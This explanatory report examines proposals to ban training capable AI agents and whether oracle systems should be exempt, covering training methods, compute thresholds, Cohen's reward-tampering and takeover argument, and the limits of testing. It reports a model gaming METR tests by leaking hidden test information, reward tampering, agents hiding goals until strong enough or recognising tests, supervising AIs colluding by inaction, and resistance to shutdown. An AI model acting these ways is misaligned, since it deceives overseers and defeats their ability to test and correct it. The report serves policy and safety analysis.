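# A ban on training AI agents: how it could be enforced and whether it can cover oracle systems

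## What agents, oracles and training runs are

A proposed ban on training AI agents would forbid anyone to train an AI system that pursues long-term goals and exceeds a set level of capability. Supporters fear that people could lose control of such a system once it exists, so the ban would apply before it is built. Large training runs would therefore need advance approval, and inspectors would need a way to find out what a run had produced. The ban would also have to specify how it treats systems that only predict or answer questions, because an engineer can turn some of them into agents with little further work.

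In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to achieve a goal and observes the results as it goes. An *oracle* only answers questions or makes predictions.

### One repair, done two ways

Suppose a company's web server has stopped responding. A technician describes the symptoms to an oracle and pastes in the error log. The oracle answers that the disk is probably full and gives her a command that lists the largest files. She runs it, finds years of old logs, asks which ones she can safely delete, deletes them and restarts the server. She made every change to the machine herself and could have stopped at any point.

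With an agent, she supplies a login and one instruction: get the site working again. The system lists the files, deletes the logs, restarts the server and finds that the site still does not load. It looks for a second fault, finds an expired security certificate, renews it, checks that the page loads and reports that the job is done. Both systems may draw on the same knowledge of servers, but they differ in who carries out each step and who decides the next one after seeing the result.

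Most real systems fall somewhere between these two. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
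- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

The repairing system ranks above the advising one on at least the first three items. No single item is enough to make a system an agent. A factory robot can run for long periods without an operator, yet Chan and colleagues say it lacks agency, because it works within strict confines and affects only the product in front of it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ranks systems in much the same way. It places a program that carries out a computer intrusion by itself above a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

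Putting a human between a system and its actions can limit the system less than it appears to. Steve, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed confining the most capable systems to putting pixels on a screen (he has since said that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking). A commenter responded with the example of military robots that point out snipers to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust the robot are arguably already carrying out its orders, and a technician who pastes in a system's commands without reading them is in a similar position. A legal ban has to draw a line somewhere on this scale. Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a ban that covers "long-term planning agents", roughly algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon.

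### How a developer makes a model

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights determine what output the network computes from a given input. Training is the process of adjusting them, and it happens in stages.

*Pretraining* comes first and is usually the largest. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word (a "token"), and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. In symbols, the procedure minimises

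$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. No goal in the outside world appears in that formula. Plenty of goals appear in the text, though, since much of what people write concerns somebody trying to get something done. A network that predicts an engineer's repair notes well must in effect predict what a competent engineer would do next, so a pretrained model that receives the first lines of a repair session will continue with plausible commands. This is one way for goal-directed behaviour to enter with no training on goals at all, and Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that models of this kind can perform planning tasks.

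They also cite a less obvious route, in which a simple predictive algorithm can, under some training procedures, shift its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. This requires the predictions to affect the data the system later learns from, as when a recommender system learns from clicks. Pretraining on a fixed body of text doesn't meet this condition.

All later training is called *post-training*. It commonly begins with imitation, in which people write examples of the behaviour they want and the model learns to reproduce them under the same prediction rule as before. Examples that pair questions with helpful replies push the model towards being an oracle, while records of people operating a computer, command by command, push it towards being an agent.

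In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. To train the server-repairer this way, a developer would break thousands of simulated servers in different ways, let the model issue commands, and reward it whenever the site loads at the end. The developer doesn't have to demonstrate any repairs. Training reinforces any sequence of commands that raises the score, including sequences that no engineer would use and the developer would not want. RL selects for reaching goals more directly than the other training stages do.

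METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found unwanted shortcuts of this sort when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It believes the wording of the prompts can also affect the rate of cheating, so one cannot tell from this result alone what training contributed.

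RL does not always produce an agent. A developer can reward correct answers to mathematics problems and end up with a better oracle. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that all major general-purpose models already underwent RL to improve their reasoning. A ban on all RL would therefore cover ordinary chatbots. A rule that uses RL to separate agents from oracles has to depend on which tasks earn the reward and how long they run.

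The last ingredient involves no training. A *scaffold* is ordinary software around the model, and it works in a loop:

1. It places the goal and the latest observation in the model's input.
2. The model outputs text, which may contain a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, in a web browser or on a server, for example.
4. It adds the result to the input and starts again, until the model's output signals that the task is finished.

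The weights stay the same throughout, but goal-directed behaviour can still arise here, because the loop takes a prediction of what an engineer would type and enters it on a real machine.

A developer can thus take one pretrained model and either train it on questions and answers and offer it through a chat window, or train it on long tasks and connect it to a scaffold. The developer can also do both with the same weights. Much of the dispute over oracles is about how much extra data, computing power and engineering it takes to turn a given non-agentic system into a capable agent.

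### Why regulators count operations

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number in a training run measures the run's size. For the most common kind of language model, a standard rule of thumb for the total is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. Processing each token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with a hundred billion weights, trained on ten trillion tokens, needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

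A regulator can find out how large a planned training run is before the system exists and can be tested. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why size is informative in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The general performance of large models improves predictably with more computing power. Large runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Computing power is also easier to measure and report than data or algorithms are to control.

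The count is an imperfect measure of capability, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Some specialised systems perform impressively with far less computing power than the leading general models, and better algorithms get more capability, sometimes much more, out of the same number of operations. During 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%, and Bengio and colleagues attribute that year's gains largely to something other than larger training runs. A further problem for a ban on agents is that the count can't be used to tell whether a run produced an agent or an oracle. Two runs could each use $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and produce one of each, and the training that made the difference may be a small part of either total.

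### Banning training, deployment or use

Sastry and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into a development phase, in which a company designs, trains and enhances the model, and a deployment phase, in which people put it to work, often in many copies at once. A ban can apply to training, deployment or particular uses. Under a ban on training, nobody may do the training run that would produce the server-repairer, so there are no weights for a thief to steal or an employee to leak. A ban on deployment would let a company build the system but not release it. A ban on use would leave the product on the market but forbid particular applications, such as letting it work on a hospital's servers.

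The choice between banning deployment and banning training matters because companies use their own agents internally. A deployment ban that covered only public release would still allow that use. A training ban would restrict it, but would also stop systems whose uses might all have been harmless.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of agents is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. For each agent it then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, which one can write as

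$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}.$$

The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve crosses one half. It does not mean that the agent works for that long or succeeds reliably on shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$, so the two can be far apart when success falls slowly with task length (a small $b$).

On this measure, the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation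 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the move from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Performance on work that calls for judgment lagged behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

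Figures from inside companies are lower than the benchmark suggests, though they are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI was measuring its own product. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to estimate how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes, even after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. The two sets of OpenAI figures are compatible if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Together they suggest that agents quite often finish several hours' work alone but are not yet reliable enough to leave unchecked for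 half an hour. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models attempted real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI and none met its standard for an employee.

People depend on these systems, whether or not they are reliable. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. When the company asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. A ban might once have prevented the technology from being developed, but it would now have to halt or cap an existing industry.

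### Four positions

There are roughly four positions on what to do. Some people would ban the training of capable agents but permit systems that only predict or answer. Others would base the ban on scale or capability and include oracles in it. A third group would leave training unrestricted and regulate what agents do in the world. The fourth would slow development without prohibiting it, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urges in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the second part of Amodei's piece lists five things that AI legislation needs to include.

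## The case for banning capable agents and permitting non-agentic systems

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article published in *Science* in April 2024, is the best-known statement of the proposal to ban capable agents while permitting systems that only predict or answer. In it, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should be allowed to build a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build one. Michael Cohen, the lead author, studies the likely behaviour of very advanced agents at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

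The case for a ban rests on the claims that a capable enough agent of this kind would have a strong incentive to remove humans from control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in advance. If testing worked, a regulator could examine each agent and reject the dangerous ones, so a ban on building them would be unnecessary.

### What the ban would forbid

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. A system trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to keep a company's website running for as much of the year as possible would qualify, because it compares courses of action by their expected effect on uptime over many months. A program that estimates which disk will fail next would not qualify, however accurate it is. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024, Cohen said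 that RL agents with long horizons are the central example of LTPAs in current research.

Long-term planning agents (LTPAs) are not dangerous by definition. Cohen thinks that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of which ones they are or how to make them. The ban would cover LTPAs because people do not know how to make them safe, and it would apply only above some level of capability.

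To set that level, Cohen would first list dangerous capabilities, meaning those that would indicate an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure. Experts would then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce an agent with those capabilities. The legal limit would apply to the resources, because a regulator can measure them before the agent exists.

Computing power is the obvious candidate, though Cohen calls it rough and crude. In the Center for AI Policy interview he suggested a cut-off of ten to the twenty-something FLOP, or perhaps ten to the thirty-something, depending on how the next few years went. He was illustrating a method and did not claim to know the number. The hundred-billion-weight model described earlier needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP would forbid agents trained with one sixty-thousandth of that amount,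 while a limit of $10^{30}$ would permit agents trained with more than a hundred thousand times as much.

His rule for handling the uncertainty is more definite. If an algorithm would produce arbitrarily competent plans, nobody would be allowed to run it with so much computing power that no one can rule out its escape. Doubt about whether a planned agent could escape therefore counts against the developer, whereas in many fields a government has to show some evidence of harm before it takes a product off the market.

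Cohen and colleagues add mandatory reporting and controls on production, meant to stop an unlawful agent while it is still being developed. Cohen says a government could either restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources or sign treaties under which they adopt similar rules and everybody verifies compliance. He also names smaller steps that might help in the meantime, such as export controls on hardware and requiring large companies to be more open about their safety tests.

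Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless agents. He isn't optimistic that anyone can precisely define the dangerous ones, and he doesn't think governments can safely wait until someone does. Research would reduce the problem over time, and he would relax the law once there was a way to be confident that a given LTPA was safe.

### Why a capable agent might take control

The argument for the incentive comes mainly from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". Cohen explains it step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a thought experiment that makes the developer's job as easy as possible.

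In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. An engineer points a camera at the box. Software reads the digits in the image and passes them to an agent as its reward, and the agent chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects in future. The box is right by assumption, so if something still goes wrong, a more careful choice of goal would not have prevented it.

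The agent has to work out what determines its reward. One hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that the reward equals the number on the box. Another, the proximal model, is that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent's past experience fits both equally well, because so far the camera has always seen what the box displayed. To test which is right, someone has to make the camera see a different number from the one on the box, for example by holding a piece of paper with a "1" written on it in front of the lens.

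The paper's first assumption is that a very advanced agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a human would. Cohen defends this with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what scores points. Economically valuable work is often similar, because the worker has to learn what counts as success along the way. Cohen said in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that if people can think of the camera hypothesis, an advanced agent can be expected to think of it too.

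Next, the agent acts rationally under uncertainty, which means that it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs. One can write this as an inequality. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step it could obtain if that hypothesis is true, $T$ the number of future steps whose reward counts, and $c$ the reward it expects to lose by running a test. The test is worth running when

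$$p\,g\,T > c.$$

Cohen describes a case where it isn't, in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. The left-hand side is then at most about five billionths. But if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, could gain a tenth of a point per step and has a million steps left, the left-hand side is 1,000, and almost any test would sacrifice little reward by comparison.

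The argument makes two further assumptions about that inequality. The agent must not rule out the camera hypothesis in advance, so $p$ can't be negligible, and it must be able to experiment without giving up much, so $c$ can't be large. Cohen thinks the second assumption is very likely to hold, since a brilliant agent can usually devise such an experiment. The first depends more on the setting. He says a chess program would probably not meet it, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer and a physical signal that somebody could tamper with, and a program that only moves pieces has almost no way to test which is true. An agent that does general work in the world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

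Under these assumptions, the agent runs its test and finds that the number the camera sees determines the reward. Its best plan is then to take and keep control of what the camera sees.

Taping up the piece of paper would not be enough for the agent, because people would notice and take the paper down or switch the agent off. Once its reward is at the maximum, the agent can raise its expected future reward only by making interruption less likely, and the probability of interruption never reaches zero. In Cohen's example, if building a defence against comets cuts the chance of an interruption over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent builds it, because its objective doesn't penalise using energy. According to the University of Oxford summary, the agent would compete with people for energy and leave them none to grow food, causing human extinction as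 a side effect.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent could succeed. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, at least one course of action would probably lead to a takeover. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with humans over resources.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Cohen presents it that way. The argument doesn't establish whether or when anyone will build such an agent. Cohen considered it plausible, though not particularly likely, that the necessary capability is 80 years away. He also doubts that a milder form of the argument applies to moderately capable agents. An agent too weak to seize power would be switched off when it did something that looked bad, so bad behaviour would be a poor way for it to earn reward. This answers the objection that existing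 agents haven't tried to seize power, but it also makes the argument hard to check, because it predicts nothing dramatic until an agent is capable enough to succeed.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

The most vulnerable part of the argument is the idea that the agent tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the network's weights. It doesn't follow that the finished network represents reward at all, or chooses its actions to get more of it.

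One of the Hear This Idea hosts illustrated the objection with dogs. A dog that gets treats for doing a trick may come to want treats, and might raid the cupboard for them. But a breeder could instead take ten dogs, breed from the one that does the trick best, and repeat this over many generations. The resulting dogs would be good at the trick without ever having had a treat. If RL resembles breeding, a system trained to repair servers may end up disposed to repair servers, with no desire to tamper with the reward. Human evolution seems to support the comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible, and many use contraception.

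Cohen replies that the word "reward" is misleading people. An agent that goes from one unfamiliar video game to the next must observe something that tells it what to do in each, such as the score. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, which the agent could interfere with. The same is true of an assistant that has learned to aim for the words "perfect, that's great" from its user. It has no concept of a reward signal in the developer's software, but it can still hypothesize that what matters is which sounds the microphone picks up. Cohen also argues that if a system gets far more reward than any person could, it would be surprising if it weren't trying to.

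Cohen argues that natural selection is a slow, crude optimiser that responds only to what has actually happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected human instincts. An RL algorithm with a learned model of the world could generate imaginary cases, including ones with sperm banks, and improve the agent's behaviour on those before it encounters a real one. Better algorithms should therefore remove the gap between what earned reward in the past and what earns it now.

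This reply works best for agents that have to learn new goals while they operate. It is weaker for systems whose weights are fixed after training and which receive no reward in use. Many of the agents that companies now build by putting a model in a scaffold are of this kind. Cohen partly concedes this, saying that for narrow tasks one could probably find a policy that does the job without reasoning about what the job is, though he expects agents that receive no reward in use to be of limited value in some contexts.

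Using an observation as evidence is also different from treating it as the goal. A doctor reads a thermometer to learn whether a patient has a fever, and holding it under a cold tap would only deprive her of information. Likewise, an agent whose goal concerned the server itself would have no reason to fake the monitoring data. Cohen would describe such an agent as having an enormous built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. He doesn't rule out such a bias, but says one shouldn't expect it by default in a capable, general-purpose agent.

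One of the hosts suggested that a developer could create that bias on purpose by occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that a slightly amended camera hypothesis would still fit: the reward is what the camera sees, except when the "doesn't count" button is pressed. Each such exercise makes the hypothesis a little more complicated, and enough of them might make it too complicated for the agent to consider. Cohen said he would like people to find out whether that approach is reasonable.

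*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had already approached the problem through agent design. It distinguishes between an agent altering the function that computes its reward and an agent corrupting the information that goes into that function. Using causal diagrams, it describes design principles that, in combination, can keep the agent from having an incentive to do either. Hutter also co-wrote the paper by Cohen and colleagues, and the two are consistent, since tampering results from some agent designs and not others. A regulator would then need a way to tell whether a large trained network really follows the safe design. Cohen and colleagues would say that no such method exists at present, and their ban is meant to last until one does.

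A second argument for a ban doesn't require the agent to care about reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent with nearly any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. The goal might come from a careless specification, or the system might have picked up a goal in training that matched the developer's intention on every training example but departs from it afterwards. Even an agent that cares about doing its task rather than about reward would need to keep running to do it.

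In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument that doesn't depend on the one about boxes and cameras. They start from the claim that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems always work with an objective that is somewhat wrong. They acknowledge that the results so far have mostly been benign and that developers can typically correct the objective. But they argue that once capabilities are sufficiently advanced, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe.

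These broader arguments apply to more systems but support a weaker conclusion. They give a reason to expect some pressure in a bad direction, rather than the extreme outcome that the reward argument gives a reason to expect if its assumptions hold. A system's incentive to stay in operation might be weak, or other things it has learned might outweigh it. A claim about "almost any goal" also allows exceptions, which could include the goals that developers would actually try to instil.

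Experience with real models supports only the early steps of the argument. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer saw one of its models try and fail to tamper with its reward. The shortcuts METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol are another example. Both results fit the prediction that training for a score can produce systems that pursue it by unintended means, but in neither case did the model try to keep humans from intervening.

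Supporters of the ban think this is enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown, people should evaluate the risk before taking it, and they compare advanced agents to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. These surveys record opinion and do not measure the risk, but they make the concern harder to dismiss as eccentric.

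### Why testing may not settle the matter

If the incentive depends on details of the design and training, the natural response is to test each agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, describes the difficulty of finding out whether a system would try to bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so.

If a test gives a dangerous agent a real opportunity to escape, an agent that fails the test will have escaped. The tester therefore has to fake the opportunity, for instance by running the agent in a sealed simulation where its actions don't have the effects they appear to have. That works as long as the agent can't tell the opportunity is fake. If it can tell, and it will be released only if it passes, it has every reason to behave well until it is released.

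A little arithmetic shows how quickly the value of such a test disappears. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes. A dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent which has passed is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8}.$$

If dangerous agents recognise the test a tenth of the time, a pass lowers the risk from 20% to about 2.4%. If they recognise it nine times in ten, a pass lowers the risk only to about 18%. Running more tests of the same type doesn't help much, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

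Cohen worries that $q$ could rise suddenly. He told the Center for AI Policy that researchers could spend years and publish hundreds of papers showing that a method of tricking agents works on the most advanced systems of the day. That work would be irrelevant to the first agents able to recognise the trick, so a safety record built on weaker systems would be misleading.

Some of the behaviour this requires has already appeared. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have observed AI systems deceiving people in several settings where deception was a logical step towards a goal. They also cite work on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims. They argue that an agent weaker than humans would do best to hide its goals until it was strong enough to achieve them.

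One can also read these findings as evidence in favour of testing, since researchers discovered the deception through experiments, which shows that tests can detect it in today's models. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which developers lead a system to expect that a new version will soon replace it and watch whether it tries to escape. They would allow this only in a sealed environment and with extreme care. Current tests therefore have some value despite the dilemma, but a tester can't tell from a clean result whether the agent was safe or had recognised the test, and this ambiguity gets worse as agents improve.

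AI systems could also supervise one another, with each supervisor only slightly weaker than the system it watches, and humans supervising the weakest. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team worked on a version of this. Cohen thinks it fails if the supervisors are themselves reward-seeking agents. The strongest agent could take control and set every agent's reward to the maximum, so the supervisors would gain by letting it. He says this requires no elaborate conspiracy, because the supervisors only have to do nothing. His objection relies on the same disputed premise about reward as the main argument, so anyone who rejects that premise can reject the objection too.

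### What would remain legal

A ban on capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) would leave much of AI legal, including agents below the capability limit and systems that don't plan over long periods. Bengio and colleagues think countries may find it easier to agree on a ban if they can keep most of AI's benefits.

Shortening an agent's horizon is one way to keep some of its usefulness. In the inequality above, a small $T$ makes it pointless to test whether tampering pays. Cohen's "boxed myopic AI" is designed on this principle. A person and an RL agent share a sealed room. The agent can only display text, and it counts only the reward it receives before the session ends. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can affect the reward for that session, so the agent has no incentive to influence the outside world. It can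 still learn from all its earlier sessions.

The agent might manipulate the person in the room to get undeserved praise. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this would be bad but not a disaster, and that developers could keep adjusting the system until its answers were useful. An agent that cares only about the next hour might also gain by breaking the clock so that the hour never ends, so the length of a safe horizon depends on how quickly the agent could do that. The design is also inconvenient, because everything of value has to pass through one person's understanding. Cohen's interviewer at the Center for AI Policy said that without outside intervention, businesses would build AI that lacks this kind of constraint.

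Bengio and colleagues propose something more ambitious, which they call "Scientist AI": a highly capable system that has no goals at all. It has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If $D$ is the data and $\theta$ stands for a theory, the ideal answer to a question $q$ weighs what each theory implies by how probable the theory is:

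$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid q, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D).$$

Suppose the system assigns a 70% probability to the website having stopped responding because the disk is full, and 30% to an expired certificate. If the disk is full, deleting old logs has a 90% chance of restoring the site; if the certificate has expired, the chance is 5%. When the technician asks whether deleting the logs will work, the system answers that the chance is about 65%. It doesn't delete anything, and it has no goal that depends on whether the technician acts on the answer.

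An ordinary chatbot might produce a similar sentence, but it was trained to continue text as a person would and to give answers that people like. A Scientist AI would treat what people write as something to explain. If an engineer writes "the disk is fine", the system would consider whether the disk is fine, the engineer was mistaken, or the engineer was covering up an error. Bengio and colleagues regard this difference as the basis for trusting a Scientist AI's answers, since a system that imitates people can pick up their habit of saying things that are convenient and untrue.

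They think the system would have no goals mainly because its training objective doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. The objective also has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. In agents, they argue, more computing power tends to make a misaligned goal more dangerous.

A prediction can still influence the event it is about. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage her supporters from voting. To deal with this, the authors would ask questions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything, so that the system couldn't improve its accuracy by making its forecasts come true. They would also have a second copy of the system check whether giving an answer would influence the world in unacceptable ways, and withhold the answer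 if it would.

They have three main uses in mind:

- helping human scientists to form hypotheses and design experiments
- acting as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high
- helping researchers to build more intelligent AI systems safely.

The guardrail is a backup in case a ban fails or is never enacted. The authors would prefer that nobody built generally capable agents before knowing how to control them, but if society builds them anyway, they want a trustworthy system to check what those agents do. They also warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. They leave preventing this to security measures and law.

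When the team announced *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on an online forum, one commenter liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between systems with goals and systems without. The commenter gave the example of a program that classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves", though nothing inside it has changed. The commenter also questioned the argument from a single best solution, because several world models might fit all the data and still disagree about matters that nobody can check. That would leave a very intelligent system some freedom in how it answered, and humans might not notice it using that freedom.

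Another commenter, who declined to defend Bengio's arguments directly, offered a more modest case for the same approach. The commenter argued that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when the feedback depends on outcomes in the world, when those outcomes take longer to arrive, and when the system interacts more closely with the world in the meantime. At one extreme is a system that acts several times a second for years and learns from a company's share price. At the other is a system that learns only from whether its outputs are correct. The RL used on current language models falls between them, many steps below the first.

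This second version is easier to defend because it gives a reason to think that a Scientist AI is less likely than an agent to develop goals, without claiming that it can't. The paper's own wording is stronger ("safe by design"), but the guarantee behind it holds only in the limit, as computing power increases and training gets arbitrarily close to the best solution. Any real system would stop short of that, and the paper acknowledges that full optimisation may need very large resources. It sets out a research plan, so its safety claims rest on reasoning about the design. Bengio later founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the idea.

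### Whether imitating humans is safe

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. He told Hear This Idea that, ideally, everyone would ignore his own safer agent designs and stick to imitation. He argues that an imitator tries to do what a human would do in the same situation. Since no human has ever taken over the world, an imitator that did so would be badly mispredicting human behavior, and such errors should become rarer as imitation improves.

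Cohen accepts that predicting people well can take more than human intelligence, but he distinguishes the capability inside a system from the capability in its output. To predict the next word of an essay, an imitator might do calculations that no person could do, but it would "waste" that ability on producing an essay about as good as the human author's. On this view, even a chain of imitators that supervise one another would amount to an organisation of humans, which he thinks would be good to have.

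The Scientist AI paper, which Cohen co-wrote, takes a much less favourable view of imitating humans. It lists imitation and reward maximisation as the two main ways dangerous goals could arise. A system that learned its behaviour from people could acquire their instinct for self-preservation, and it could learn to lie and act selfishly, as people sometimes do. Bengio and colleagues argue that even a system that began with human ways of thinking could become more powerful than any person, because it can exchange information very quickly and run as many copies in parallel.

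The two positions are partly compatible because they set different standards. Cohen's exemption requires only that an imitator wouldn't take over the world. The paper is about which systems people should build and rely on, and an imitator that never seizes power may still give dishonest advice. One can consistently hold that the law should permit imitators and that researchers should prefer something better.

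They also mean different things by "imitator". Cohen means a system that has learned only to imitate, and he accepts that retraining it towards another objective might unlock its hidden abilities, perhaps easily. When the Center for AI Policy asked him about the chatbots of 2024, he called them an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, and owed most of their ability to imitating text. Chatbots have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, so his exemption would cover a model that has only been pretrained, but few of the products people use.

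Disagreement remains about large numbers of copies. Cohen's argument works well for one imitator in a familiar situation. It is less clear what it implies for a million imitators that work at high speed and share everything they learn, because no human has ever been in that position and so there is no behaviour to copy. Groups of humans have also seized power many times, so whether it is reassuring to compare the imitators to an organisation depends on the kind of organisation.

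Cohen's work on another design shows why unfamiliar situations are a problem. A *quantiliser* imitates a person but draws only from the best-scoring fraction of the things that person might do. If it keeps the top fraction $f$, it can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/f$, so actions that a human would almost never take should stay rare. But in a new situation, an imitator can't be sure what a human would do, so it gives a small probability to many actions merely because it can't exclude them. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of one in a million, and the quantiliser keeps the top trillionth. The upper limit on that action's probability is then $10^{-6} \times 10^{12} = 10^6$. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this limit has no effect, and Cohen says the system is then just optimising.

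He proposes an imitator that acts only when it is confident about what a human would do, and otherwise requests a demonstration. He has done theoretical work on such a system. It would partly address the concern about unfamiliar situations, but a person must be available to give the demonstrations, and a million fast copies would request a great many.

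## The case for banning by scale or capability, oracles included

Under Cohen and colleagues' ban, anybody could still train an oracle of any size. Some other supporters of a ban think this exemption would defeat the ban's purpose. They would limit the size of training runs or the capability of the resulting systems, for both oracles and agents.

### Why agency may be the wrong test

Suppose a company trains a model that answers questions in any scientific field as well as the best specialist, and sells access to it through a chat window. The model doesn't run commands or pursue goals between questions. A ban on long-term planning agents wouldn't cover it, and there are several reasons to think this would be a mistake.

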